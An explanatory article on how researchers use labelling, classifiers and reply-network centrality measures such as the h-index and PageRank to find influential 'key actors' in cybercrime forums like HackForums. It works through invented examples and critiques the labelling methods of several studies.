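# Using machine learning to find influential actors in cybercrime forums, and the risks of misuse

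## Cybercrime forums and why analysts look for a few accounts

An underground forum is an online message board where people discuss and trade cybercrime tools, stolen data, services and know-how. Large forums have hundreds of thousands of accounts. Most post little and do little damage, while a small number build, sell or spread most of what harms people outside the forum. Since the 2010s, researchers and security companies have written programs to find this small number automatically, using posting histories, the wording of posts and who replies to whom. Researchers usually call these accounts "key actors", or "key hackers" in some papers, but they disagree on whether influence, sales, skill or a criminal record makes an account "key".

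### How a forum works

Most underground forums run on the same off-the-shelf software as hobby forums, and most are on the open web rather than the Tor anonymity network. *CrimeBB* (Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) describes their common layout. A forum is divided into boards, each with a subject such as hacking, gaming or currency exchange. A member starts a thread on a board by writing the first post, and others add replies, which can cite the particular post they answer. Every member has a profile page, which typically shows the registration date, the number of posts and a reputation score. Members also send each other private messages. Researchers who copy the public pages can't see these messages, so studies of them depend on someone leaking a forum's whole database, as happened with the forum Nulled.

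Anyone can register for free on an open forum, but some sections stay hidden until a member pays for an upgrade, earns enough reputation or writes a minimum number of posts. Closed forums admit people by invitation or for a substantial fee. For *Crime VIP*, Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2026) spent five years copying a closed Russian-English forum. They expect its members to be more skilled and more committed than most, since getting an invitation requires prior contacts and people who pay a fee usually want to earn it back. The forum also has an inner board, which members can join only if others vouch and vote for them.

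Fraud is easy when traders are strangers who use pseudonyms and cannot go to court, so forums have many ways to limit it. Members give each other positive or negative votes, and the software turns these, sometimes along with completed deals, into the reputation score beside the account name. Under escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) reports escrow on the Russian-language forum exploit.in, along with guarantors who mediate deals and security deposits that moderators demand from sellers. On other forums, moderators verify traders, expel scammers and delete posts on forbidden subjects. Members can often take disputes to a dedicated board. On the closed forum studied in *Crime VIP*, the arbitration board was among the five busiest in each year from 2023 to 2025.

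HackForums, the largest English-language hacking forum on the open web, had no official escrow service. Instead, its administrators introduced recorded contracts in June 2018 and made them compulsory for all deals from March 2019. One member writes down what each side owes and names the other party, who has 72 hours to accept or refuse. If the other party accepts, both carry out their parts, mark the contract complete and may rate each other. Either can open a dispute, which makes the terms visible to other paying members even if the two had kept them private. *Turning Up the Dial* (Vu, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) analysed the 188,236 contracts from the system's first two years. The parties had completed 43% of them and kept the terms of 88% private, so an outsider can usually see who dealt with whom and in what kind of deal, but not what they exchanged. New members struggled to find trading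 partners because they had no reputation, and they could only build one by trading. Many got round this with small currency exchanges.

### Who is on the forums

In *Characterizing Eve*, Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues (2018) add two roles, based on their reading of HackForums, to an older division of forum members into producers, advertisers and buyers. Re-distributors modify malware that others have published or leaked and pass it on. Teachers write tutorials on attack tools and sometimes run a help desk for them. There is also a large group of novices, many of them teenagers, whom more experienced members hold in contempt.

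Jeannot and colleagues draw finer distinctions among the sellers and buyers of one product, the crypter, which disguises malware so that antivirus software misses it. Some sellers operate much like software companies, with subscriptions, regular updates and customer support. Others sell the program itself, take orders through an automated chat account, or do each job by hand. The fifth type consists of frauds and incompetents, and experienced members of exploit.in think most crypter sellers belong to it. The main buyers are people running malware campaigns. Others are one-time customers or buy the source code to set up themselves, and a few want to hire a developer for $5,000 to $15,000 a month.

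Finding the important accounts automatically is difficult because an account that advertises constantly may have nothing real to sell, and because people change roles. *Characterizing Eve* cites interviews and surveys with the operators of "booter" services, which knock a website or game server offline for a fee. Most of these operators had begun as customers.

### Why analysts want a shortlist

*Can We Unmask the Underground?* (Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii, 2026) uses a copy of HackForums containing 42,474,325 posts by 716,058 members, written between January 2007 and September 2024. At ten seconds a post, one person working full-time would need nearly sixty years to read them all.

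Much of that reading would be wasted. *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums* (Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 85,000 people had registered on the closed forum, but only 34,000 had ever posted and 25,000 had ever started a thread. *Characterizing Eve* states the general view that the vast majority of active users are involved in minor deviance at most, and that few commit serious crime.

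*Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) complicates this a little. The study used a large language model to classify the opening posts of threads on Nulled, from January 2015 to May 2016, as benign, grey or crime-related. On 100 posts that four researchers had labelled by hand, the model's accuracy was 83%. It classified about a quarter of the opening posts as crime-related and about 41% as grey, meaning that their legality depends on context. The paper reports that more than a third of the people who started threads disclosed crime at least once and that over two-thirds never did. Both figures cannot be exactly right, but the split is roughly one to two. That is a lot of people disclosing crime, but only 33,127 of the 299,682 accounts that posted ever started a thread, and a post can count as crime-related without showing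 serious offending. The category includes requests for help compiling a remote-access trojan and giveaways of cracked accounts. The study measures how openly people talk about crime, so the number of serious offenders remains unknown.

Trading is more concentrated among a few users than discussion is. Vu and colleagues found that about 5% of the users who made contracts on HackForums took part in over 70% of them. A short list of the most active traders would also mislead, because currency exchange made up about three-quarters of the completed contracts whose terms were public. Some of that exchange may launder criminal money, but ranking users by number of contracts would probably put money changers well above the people who write malware.

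Several groups want a better list than that. Threat intelligence firms gather information about attackers and their methods so that defenders can prepare, but they have far more material than their staff can read. *Identifying Key Expert Actors in Cybercrime Forums Based on Their Technical Expertise* gives this volume as the reason why researchers began looking for key actors. The security company Sophos, in *Using AI to identify cybercrime masterminds*, scored a sample of 359 forum users on skill, commitment and activity to pick out the key actors. A company's own security team would use such a list more narrowly, to learn early which software flaws and tools capable people are discussing and fix its own systems before an attack. This hope is realistic because, as *Crime VIP* points out, forum members often discuss a technique before it appears in any threat intelligence report.

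Police want to know whom to investigate and whom to approach before an investigation becomes necessary. Britain's National Crime Agency interviewed young people involved in cybercrime, found that many had come to it through gaming, and began working with the games industry on prevention. Criminologists study how someone moves from a gaming board to selling malware, so they need the histories of many key actors but not their names. *Characterizing Eve* is relevant to both groups. It looks for users likely to become of interest to law enforcement and argues that these people would benefit most from intervention.

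### CrimeBB, the shared archive

Many academic studies of these forums use CrimeBB, a dataset that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares with other researchers. The Centre, founded at the University of Cambridge in 2015, builds the dataset with a program that copies forum pages and returns for new posts. The first release, in 2018, had about 48 million posts from four forums. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports that by 2025 it had more than 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages (English, Russian, German, Arabic, Spanish and Vietnamese), with the oldest from 2002. Studies use different versions of the dataset, and Hassane Amadou and colleagues describe one with about 110 million posts, 6 million members and 36 forums.

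CrimeBB records each post's text, author, time and any earlier post it cites, along with whatever the author's profile page shows, including reputation. The Centre stores only text and notes where an image or attachment appeared, because downloading those files could bring in malware or images of child abuse. Other gaps also matter when looking for key actors. The copying program doesn't collect private messages, posts that moderators deleted before its first visit, or the profiles of members who have never posted. As of 2025, CrimeBB contained only open forums, while serious offenders tend to gather in closed ones; the Centre distributes the closed forum from *Crime VIP* as a separate dataset. Trade is also moving to chat services such as Telegram, which Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin’ Alive*, call a popular alternative for stolen data.

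Only academic researchers may use the archive, and only for research. They must first sign a legal agreement, and each project needs its own ethics approval. The 2018 paper by Pastrana and colleagues explains that access is restricted because someone with the whole collection could use it to identify forum members, even though the pages are public. *Crime VIP*, whose dataset is shared under similar terms, says recipients must not try to identify anyone, and reports no known breach of the CrimeBB agreements in eight years. By 2025 the Centre's agreements covered 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries. Firms that sell threat intelligence do not qualify and have to collect their own data.

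### The basic terms, with invented examples

In an imaginary forum with 1,000 accounts, an analyst reads the full history of 200 and marks each one "key actor" or "not". These marks are **labels**. A **classifier** is a program that uses labelled examples to sort new cases into such categories. From the 200, it might derive the rule that accounts which start many threads on the malware board and draw long runs of replies are usually key actors. It would then apply that rule to the 800 accounts nobody has read.

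A **text embedding** is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. With lists of only two numbers, "Fresh logins, discount for bulk" might become (0.9, 0.1), "new batch of accounts, cheaper by the hundred" might become (0.8, 0.2), and "which graphics card should I buy?" could become (0.1, 0.9). The two advertisements share no words, but their numbers are close. Real embeddings typically have between 256 and 1,536 numbers. Hassane Amadou and colleagues represent an account's profile details, threads and replies with a single embedding, so that a program can compare whole accounts.

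A **reply network** is a graph in which each point is an account and each arrow is a reply. If account A starts a thread offering a tool, B, C and D reply, and A answers B, the graph has arrows from B, C and D to A and one from A to B. This makes A look like the centre of the group, but the arrows would be the same if B, C and D were customers complaining that A had cheated them. *Characterizing Eve* therefore also uses reputation votes, where available, to mark a relationship as positive, negative or neutral.

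Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 accounts carry the label "key actor", and that the classifier flags 25 accounts, 15 of them correctly. **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that are labelled key actors, here 15 out of 25, or 0.60. **Recall** is the share of labelled key actors that the classifier flags, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

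Researchers prefer these measures to plain accuracy because key actors are rare. A program that flagged nobody would be right about 980 of the 1,000 accounts but have a recall of zero. A program that flagged everybody would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.02. Its F1 score would be about 0.04 because F1 uses the harmonic mean, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.51. *Characterizing Eve* used a classifier to find threads that ask a question, with a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 score of 0.86.

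In a full project, analysts first decide what kind of account they are looking for and label a set of examples. They then score accounts on simple measures such as activity, reputation and position in the reply network, or train a classifier on both the text and the network. The target is sometimes narrower, such as sellers, malware developers or technical experts. Because one person may run several accounts, analysts also try to link accounts run by the same person. Finally, they check the flagged accounts against evidence the program did not have and pass the list to the people who will watch the accounts, warn possible victims or open an investigation.

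## Deciding who counts as a key actor and labelling accounts

Studies define key actors in conflicting ways, and every common way of labelling accounts has faults. Two programs could search the same forum and return lists with no accounts in common, with each list correct under the definition used to produce it.

### Four definitions and five accounts

In *Characterizing Eve*, Pastrana and colleagues define key actors by their links to crime. An account qualifies if there is evidence that its owner distributes malware, offers ready-made tools for knocking servers offline, or uses such tools on other people. Hughes, Collier and Hutchings, in *From playing games to committing crimes* (2019), studied a forum about cheating in online games and widened this definition to include people who share cheats and cracking tutorials that may be legal, because sharing them can lead to offending later.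 This suits their aim of finding the people whom an early intervention would help most.

*EUREKHA* (Amadou, Motii and colleagues, 2024) starts with nearly the same list of offences but adds that the user must be influential. (Amadou and Motii later worked on *Can We Unmask the Underground?* as well.) Other researchers use influence alone, usually measured by centrality in the reply network. However, Hughes and colleagues cite Johnsen and Franke's finding that centrality favours people who communicate a lot over people who have influence.

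*KADetector* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2018) defines key actors as all-rounders who can exploit software flaws, build tools, sell them and turn the proceeds into money, and on whom less skilled members depend. It classes ordinary vendors as non-key, along with buyers, victims, technical enthusiasts, administrators and moderators. This comes close to ruling out a definition based on the number of completed sales. Someone who resells thousands of stolen accounts without building anything would top a list ranked by sales but be labelled non-key in *KADetector*.

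The last common definition of a key actor is based on technical expertise. *Identifying Key Expert Actors in Cybercrime Forums Based on Their Technical Expertise* borrows a scheme that the criminologists Bouchard and Nguyen developed to study the cannabis trade. The scheme rates people on skill and commitment, meaning how far they concentrate on one kind of crime. "Professionals" have both qualities, "pro-amateurs" have only skill, "average career criminals" have only commitment and "amateurs" have neither. Only the professionals count as key actors. *Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis* (2018) uses a much looser test for an "expert", whose conditions include having mentioned a catalogued software vulnerability in a post.

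An invented forum with five accounts shows how far apart these definitions are.

| Account | Threads started | Replies written | Reputation | Completed sales | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 | Arrested for taking a school's website offline with a rented booter |
| Birch | 300 | 6,000 | 900 | 0 | Writes guides and answers newcomers' questions |
| Cedar | 60 | 450 | 250 | 800 | Resells stolen streaming accounts |
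| Dogwood | 6 | 30 | 40 | 2 | Writes working attack code for newly published software flaws |
| Elm | 25 | 900 | 20 | 0 | Talks about games |

If the definition of a key actor is based on links to crime, with arrests as the evidence, Ash is the key actor. Birch is the key actor if the definition is based on influence, Cedar if it is based on sales, and Dogwood if it is based on expertise. Elm is not a key actor under any of these definitions, although a program that ranked accounts by number of replies would put Elm second.

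Each of these choices is reasonable, since a streaming company has good reason to care about Cedar and a bank's security team about Dogwood. But together they make "a few key actors" less definite than it sounds. Pastrana and colleagues found 113 key actors among 572,000 HackForums accounts, or 0.02%. In the expertise study, key actors made up about 4% of the study population, which Sophos gives as 14 people out of 359. Those 359 were the people with more than three relevant posts, out of 2,321 in the network. The same 14 people would be 0.6% of the whole network.

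### How researchers have labelled accounts

Pastrana and colleagues built their list of HackForums key actors from five sources, all of which required work by hand.

| Source | What the researchers did | Key actors |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of arrests and prosecutions | Searched police notices, forum threads, social media and security researchers' blogs for HackForums users in trouble with the law | 49 |
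| Flashpoint, a private intelligence company | Obtained usernames that the company considered of interest | 9 |
| Close neighbours | Took the users who interacted most with the people above and read their posts for evidence of cybercrime | 22 |
| Tool advertisements | Searched for threads advertising 300 well-known remote-access trojans and worked out who had written or redistributed them | 35 |
| Compilation threads | Followed members' lists of popular tools back to the original advertisements | 15 |

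This gave 130 people, and the team found accounts for 113 of them in the data. The forum may have removed the other 17 accounts, or their owners may have changed names. Some of the 113 accounts may also belong to the same person.

This list is best described as people whom careful readers, with some outside help, believed to be involved in cybercrime. Of the 130, 72 came from the last three rows, where the evidence was the researchers' own reading of the forum. Only 49 came from reports of arrests and prosecutions.

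Hughes and colleagues had even less outside help, because they had no information about police activity on the forum they studied, MPGH. They chose 84 key actors by hand from about 84,000 active members. They started with boards likely to interest the police, looked for threads with many posts and positive replies, and picked out members who had released hacking or cheating tools or advertised booters. The 84 also include 25 members whom the team noticed because they interacted heavily with people already on the list. The team checked each of these before adding them. (The published categories add up to 87, presumably because a few members fit more than one.) The researchers say their choices may not represent the whole forum.

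To label a larger set of accounts, Amadou and colleagues first used a program to select candidates from 5,500 HackForums users. They filtered users by activity (at least 400 replies and 20 threads), involvement in selling, and a reputation above 100. They also searched for advertisements for the same 300 trojans and for words such as "botnet", "crypter", "virus" and "hack". This left 1,600 candidates, though it is unclear from the paper whether a candidate had to meet every criterion or only some. The team then spent two months reading the candidates' posts and labelled 794 of them as key hackers. They labelled the remaining 4,706 users as non-key.

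Some studies use the forum's reputation scores to decide who counts as a key actor, without reading any posts. Hughes and colleagues mention 2018 work by Marin and colleagues that used reputation scores to validate its predictions of key actors. The simplest version ranks members by reputation and labels everyone above a cutoff, such as the top 10%, as a key actor. This takes almost no effort and covers every account. The scores also come from votes by members, who know the forum far better than an outside researcher does.

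A cutoff of this kind is weak because it would find key actors on any forum, even one about gardening, since every forum has a top 10%. Reputation also depends on how much people write. Hughes and colleagues cite research by Zhang and Li in which reputation correlated strongly with measures such as members' number of replies and average post length. This system would therefore rate Birch much higher than Dogwood.

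### What the labels miss

Arrest records cover only people the police have caught. An offender enters a dataset like that of Pastrana and colleagues only if their forum name also appeared in a report that a search engine could find. Such a dataset probably over-represents careless offenders and those in countries whose police publicise cybercrime cases. A program trained on these labels may become good at recognising careless people. The team warned that its outside sources could have biased the results.

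Arrests also come late. The expertise study defends its definition on the grounds that evidence of criminal success comes from past crimes, whereas an analyst can assess expertise before an attack. That is a fair argument, but the study's measure has problems too. It infers skill from the attack methods associated with the vulnerabilities someone mentions, using difficulty ratings from MITRE, an American research organisation. Someone who pastes a security bulletin into a thread could get the same rating as the person who wrote the attack code. Sophos acknowledges that relying on MITRE's ratings limits the analysis.

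Unlabelled accounts pose a different problem. In their statistical model, Pastrana and colleagues counted all of the about 245,500 accounts outside the list of known key actors as "not a key actor", although nobody had shown that these people were uninvolved. The team's methods later flagged 80 of these accounts, and a manual check found that all 80 were offering or asking for illegal goods and services, such as malware, booters or stolen accounts.

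This shows that the supposed negatives included people close to the definition of a key actor, and probably some who met it. It doesn't prove that the original list missed 80 key actors, because asking where to buy a booter is very different from running one, and the team had selected these accounts partly because they used hacking terms. In machine learning, data in which only some of the positives are labelled is called "positive and unlabelled". Treating the unlabelled accounts as negative trains a program to overlook people it should find.

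Fraud causes errors in the other direction. A person who advertises a trojan may have stolen it, or may be distributing an infected copy to break into other members' computers. Pastrana and colleagues removed both kinds of advertiser when they noticed them. This takes judgement, because fraudulent advertisements use the same words as real ones and a keyword search can't separate them. On exploit.in, where experienced members think most crypter sellers are frauds or incompetents, labels based on advertisements alone could be mostly wrong.

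A simpler problem with keywords is that they also match harmless posts. Someone who wants help removing a virus uses the word "virus", and people who play online games often talk about hacks and bots, so Elm could easily pass a keyword test.

### Circular labels and how far manual review helps

The most serious objection to many of these datasets is that the labels and the predictions come from the same information. Amadou and colleagues selected their candidates by activity, reputation and keywords, then trained a model whose inputs include each user's thread count, post count, reputation and thread text. If the model learns to identify key hackers as active users with high reputations who write about botnets, it has only recovered the rule used to select the candidates.

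The same thing happens less obviously elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues looked for key actors in threads with many posts and positive replies. In their statistical model, one of the best predictors was the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a member has started *h* threads with at least *h* replies each. People chosen from popular threads will tend to have a high h-index, because it reflects how many popular threads they have started. Pastrana and colleagues found that "rat", the abbreviation for remote-access trojan, was the most common term in their key actors' threads. They noted that this was to be expected, since they had found many of these people by searching for advertisements for such trojans.

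Amadou and colleagues can reply that people, not a formula, made the final decision. This reply is good up to a point, and their figures show roughly how good. The reviewers rejected 806 of the 1,600 candidates. A program that had perfectly learned only the preselection rule would flag all 1,600 candidates, including all 794 key hackers, giving a recall of 1. Its precision would be 794 out of 1,600, or about 0.50, and its F1 score about 0.66.

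EUREKHA's best F1 score is 0.87, so its model seems to have learned something about what the reviewers were looking for. But a program with no information about hacking would already score 0.66, which is a high baseline. It would also be 85% accurate, because it would correctly classify the 794 key hackers and the 3,900 users who never became candidates.

Manual review doesn't address the objection for those 3,900 users, because the reviewers could remove people from the list of candidates but couldn't add anyone to it. In the invented forum, Dogwood has 30 replies, 6 threads and a reputation of 40. If the activity and reputation thresholds were compulsory, Dogwood would be labelled "non-key" without anyone reading those posts, and a model that correctly flagged Dogwood would be marked wrong. This could well happen with real experts. Sophos found that the more skilled people in its sample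 posted less often, although many had written a good number of posts over the years.

The paper does not report checking a random sample of the 3,900 rejected users for missed key hackers, which would take only a modest amount of extra reading. If the reviewers read 300 and found no key hackers, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected users were key hackers, or at most 39 people. If they found 15, the best estimate would be 195 missed, bringing the total in the dataset to nearly 1,000 instead of 794.

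### Measuring whether annotators agree

Amadou and colleagues describe their ground truth as subjective and say that annotator bias may have influenced it. One way to check how subjective labels are is to have two people label the same accounts separately and compare the results.

Suppose two annotators each read 100 accounts and mark them as follows.

| | Annotator B: key | Annotator B: not key | Total |
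|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: key** | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| **Annotator A: not key** | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| **Total** | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 accounts, which sounds good. However, both of them say "not key" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they were guessing. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

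$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Annotator A marks 18% of the accounts as key and annotator B marks 17%. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would say "key" for 0.18 × 0.17, or about 3%, of accounts and both would say "not key" for 0.82 × 0.83, or about 68%. Chance agreement is therefore about 71%, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.711}{1 - 0.711} \approx 0.48$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators achieved slightly less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is worrying because, of the 25 accounts that at least one annotator marked as key, both marked only 10. With annotator A's labels as the ground truth, annotator B's labels would have an F1 score of only 0.57.

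Kappa depends heavily on how rare the label is. If the same two people had disagreed on the same number of accounts but each had marked about half of all accounts as key, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. Good agreement on a common category may therefore not carry over to a rare one such as key actors.

That matters because researchers do report agreement on forum data, but nearly always for posts or threads. Di Tizio, Atondo Siu and colleagues (2023), in *A Graph-based Stratified Sampling Methodology for the Analysis of (Underground) Forums*, had researchers sort HackForums posts by type of crime and obtained kappas between 0.68 and 0.80. They treat anything above 0.6 as substantial agreement. For *REST* (2020), five annotators sorted 1,350 threads from three security forums into four categories, with kappas of about 0.70, 0.79 and 0.93 depending on the forum. (With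 more than two annotators, researchers use a related measure called Fleiss' kappa.)

Jeannot and colleagues report the highest figures. They used ChatGPT to extract details from threads about crypters and checked 100 threads by hand. ChatGPT correctly identified the author as a seller, a buyer or neither in 98% of cases, and its labels for the seller's pricing model agreed with independent human labels at a kappa of 0.96. Both questions are much easier than whether someone is a key actor, because people usually state in their advertisements whether they are selling and how customers pay, but don't state in their posts how important they are.

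Pastrana and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues, and Amadou and colleagues give no agreement figures for their key-actor labels. *Characterizing Eve* reports substantial agreement between the three annotators who labelled 2,200 posts to train its question classifier, but reports no equivalent for the 113 accounts on which its main results depend. The expertise study doesn't need annotators to pick its key actors, because a clustering program groups people by their scores. Anyone with the data could repeat that procedure, but getting the same groups wouldn't show that the scores measure expertise well.

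Annotators would probably agree less about accounts than about posts, because they have to weigh years of posts, guess whether the goods were real and decide how important someone must be to count as a key actor. Even simpler labels can be hard to assign. *Under the Underground* (2018), which tried to predict which public posts lead to private messages, reports that manual labelling was "even more difficult than expected".

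### What a sound labelling protocol would contain

Research on posts already contains most of the parts of a better protocol. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make sexual images of people without their consent, is a good model. Two researchers independently labelled 400 posts, using a codebook that lists what each label includes and excludes, with examples. They discussed their disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained. The paper reports the level of agreement before these discussions, 0.71, which is the useful figure because resolving every disagreement guarantees full agreement afterwards.

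A codebook for key actors needs rules for the cases on which the definitions conflict, including resellers who build nothing, moderators, suspected frauds and people who stopped posting years ago. Annotators also need a "cannot tell" option. The dataset should distinguish accounts that someone has reviewed and rejected from accounts that nobody has reviewed.

Choosing which accounts to read is harder. Based on figures from *Characterizing Eve*, a random sample of 1,000 HackForums accounts would contain an average of 0.2 known key actors, so annotators could read them all without finding one. Filtering by activity solves this but brings back the circularity. As a compromise, Di Tizio and colleagues grouped members by how many posts they had written and drew equal numbers of posts from each group. Compared with a sample that kept the forum's natural proportions, this raised one classifier's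 average recall from 0.43 to 0.56 and left its precision at 0.62. The classifier sorted posts by crime type, so the gain may not carry over to classifying accounts, but a sample built this way would at least include some people who rarely post.

Annotators should also work without seeing the measures that the classifier will use. Reputation scores and post counts are easy to hide, but it is harder to hide that a thread has 300 replies. Evidence from outside those measures, such as court records, completed contracts or rulings on a forum's dispute board, is better still. If a language model suggests labels, at least some of the human labels should come from people who haven't seen its suggestions, because people can easily accept a plausible answer without checking it.

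Each label should include its source and the date from which it applies. Other researchers could then train a program only on people who advertised tools and test whether it finds people whom police arrested. Success would be fairly strong evidence that the program had learned something beyond a single team's search method. The date matters because a program meant to spot people early must not learn from what they posted after they became notorious.

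The list of labels needs protection because calling an account a key actor amounts to an accusation. Pastrana and colleagues did not publish theirs, for ethical reasons. Amadou and colleagues matched some usernames to reports of arrests, but later found that some of the users may have changed their names or may not have been involved in cybercrime.

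## Scoring accounts by activity, reputation and position in the reply network

Labelling accounts by hand takes months, but a program can score every account on a forum using only its public pages, which show how much each person writes, their reputation and who replies to them. Analysts can rank accounts by these scores, or put the scores into a statistical model along with a list of known key actors. This narrows the search a great deal. The main weakness is that most of the scores rise with how much people write, so quiet key actors are easy to miss.

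### From replies to centrality

Pastrana and colleagues draw an arrow from account V to account W if V quotes a post by W or if V replies in a thread that W started. Under this rule, everyone who replies in a thread has an arrow to the person who started it, even if they are only arguing with each other. Members who start popular threads therefore collect arrows quickly.

The simplest measure of centrality is in-degree, the number of accounts with an arrow pointing to a given account. Studies often divide it by the number of other accounts. Out-degree counts the arrows pointing from the account to others, so it is high for someone who replies to many people.

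Betweenness measures how often an account lies on the shortest route between two others:

$$C_B(i) = \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{g_{jk}(i)}{g_{jk}}$$

Here $g_{jk}$ is the number of shortest routes from account *j* to account *k*, and $g_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through account *i*. A high value suggests a go-between who links people with no direct contact.

Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to replies from important accounts. An account's score is proportional to the total score of the accounts that reply to it. PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, adds the rule that each account divides its score equally among the accounts it replies to:

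$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{j \to i} \frac{PR(j)}{L(j)}$$

*N* is the number of accounts, *L(j)* is the number of accounts that *j* replies to, and *d* is usually 0.85. The first term gives every account a small score even if nobody replies to it. Since each score depends on the others, a program starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they stop changing.

The four-account network from the first section shows how the measures differ. Account A starts a thread. B, C and D reply, and A answers only B.

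| Account | In-degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (scaled to add up to 1) | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

A has a betweenness of 2 because the routes from C to B and from D to B both pass through A. B received only one reply but has almost the same PageRank as A, because A answered nobody else and so B receives all of the score that A passes on. If A had also answered C and D, A's PageRank would still be 0.48 but B's would fall to 0.17. A single reply rarely matters this much in a network of thousands of accounts, but a customer can still score highly just by getting an answer from a popular seller.

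### The forum h-index and the interest score

Pastrana and colleagues also borrowed the h-index, which universities use to measure the impact of a researcher's publications. A member whose threads have 12, 9, 5, 4 and 1 replies has an h-index of 4, because four threads have at least four replies each, but fewer than five have at least five. The h-index can't be higher than the number of threads a member has started, so a single thread with 5,000 replies gives an h-index of only 1. The measure therefore favours people who attract attention repeatedly. The team also counted each member's threads with at least 10, 50 and 100 replies.

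Their interest score shows which boards a person cares about:

$$\text{interest} = 3 \times \text{threads} + \text{posts}$$

The team scored a person's interest in each board by adding their posts to three times their threads, because starting a thread shows more interest than replying. Someone with 5 threads and 20 posts on a hacking board scores 35 there. If the same person has 2 threads and 40 posts on a gaming board, they score 46 there, and gaming appears to be their main interest. Giving threads more weight is reasonable, but the number three is a judgement. With a weight of ten, the hacking board would score higher, by 70 to 60.

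The score is most useful for following one person over time. The known key actors on HackForums gradually lost interest in gaming and became slightly more interested in coding and technology, but their main interests remained hacking, trading and general discussion. They also asked fewer questions later on. Of the 34 who had posted for at least four years, most asked more than half of their questions in their first or second year.

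### The HackForums study

Later studies have largely followed the method that Pastrana and colleagues used to search HackForums for more key actors. The team started with the 245,636 accounts that had been active since 2009 and had more than five posts, excluding the forum's administrator. It had already identified 113 of these accounts as key actors through sources such as arrest reports and tool advertisements. The team used three methods to find accounts similar to those 113, then filtered the results by vocabulary.

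One method was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measures. The team started with measures of activity, reputation and popularity, and removed those that added little until 15 remained. Before fitting the model, the team excluded in-degree, out-degree and eigenvector centrality because they overlapped too closely with other measures.

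The h-index had the clearest effect:

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = -9.372 + 0.178 \times h + \text{other measures}$$

Each extra point of h-index multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a key actor by $e^{0.178}$, or about 1.2, and ten points multiply them by about 5.9. But an account with zero on every measure has odds of only about 1 to 11,750, and an h-index of 30 would raise them only to about 1 to 56 if every other measure stayed at zero. Posts in the hacking, market and coding sections also raise the odds, while posts about gaming or currency exchange lower them. Each negative reputation vote raises the odds by 1.8%, perhaps because malware sellers make enemies.

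The regression found only 12 of the 108 known key actors. The team had already removed five accounts that distorted the model, presumably all key actors, since the number of known key actors fell from 113 to 108. The false-alarm rate rounds to 0.00%, which in a group this large means at most about 12 wrong flags, so at least half of the flagged accounts were known key actors. The model would probably do worse on new accounts, because the team tested it on the same accounts they had used to fit it. The measures also covered each person's whole time on the forum, so the result gives little indication of whether the model could spot someone early.

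The second method was k-means clustering, which divides accounts into a chosen number of groups so that each account is close to its group's average. It doesn't use the labels, so the team could check afterwards which groups the known key actors were in. The smallest of the 14 groups had 223 accounts, of which 22 (9.9%) were key actors, roughly 200 times the overall rate of 0.046%. Its members averaged 11,615 posts and an h-index of 32. Two larger groups of active members, with 2,387 and 10,323 accounts, contained 31 and 32 key actors. Together, the three groups contained 75% of the known key actors but only 5% of the accounts.

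I think this is the study's best evidence that scoring works, since an analyst who read only that 5% would save a lot of time. But even in the best group, nine out of ten accounts had no key-actor label.

For the third method, the team looked for accounts with direct links to at least three known key actors. They combined this list with the roughly 200 unlabelled accounts in the smallest cluster and the 88 accounts that the regression gave a probability of at least 10%, which produced 285 candidates.

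The team filtered the candidates using topic analysis, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. For each candidate, a program extracted 28 typical nouns from the titles and first posts of the threads they had started. Eighty candidates passed the filter, which required that at least 20% of these words also appear on a list of words common among the known key actors, and that at least two be hacking terms such as "crypter" or "botnet".

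| How the candidate was found | Candidates | Passed the word filter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression only | 52 | 22 | 42% |
| Cluster only | 165 | 34 | 21% |
| Links to key actors only | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| Regression and cluster | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| Links and cluster | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| All three | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Pastrana and colleagues conclude that combining methods helps. The 70% in the last row supports this, but it comes from only ten accounts, and accounts found by exactly two methods passed less often than those found by the regression alone.

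The requirement for two hacking terms also accounted for most of the filter's rejections. Outside the regression-only group, even the least similar candidate shared 29% of its words with the list, so the 20% rule excluded nobody there. The term requirement must therefore have accounted for at least 175 of the 205 rejections. In practice, the last step was a keyword search and had the usual problems of one.

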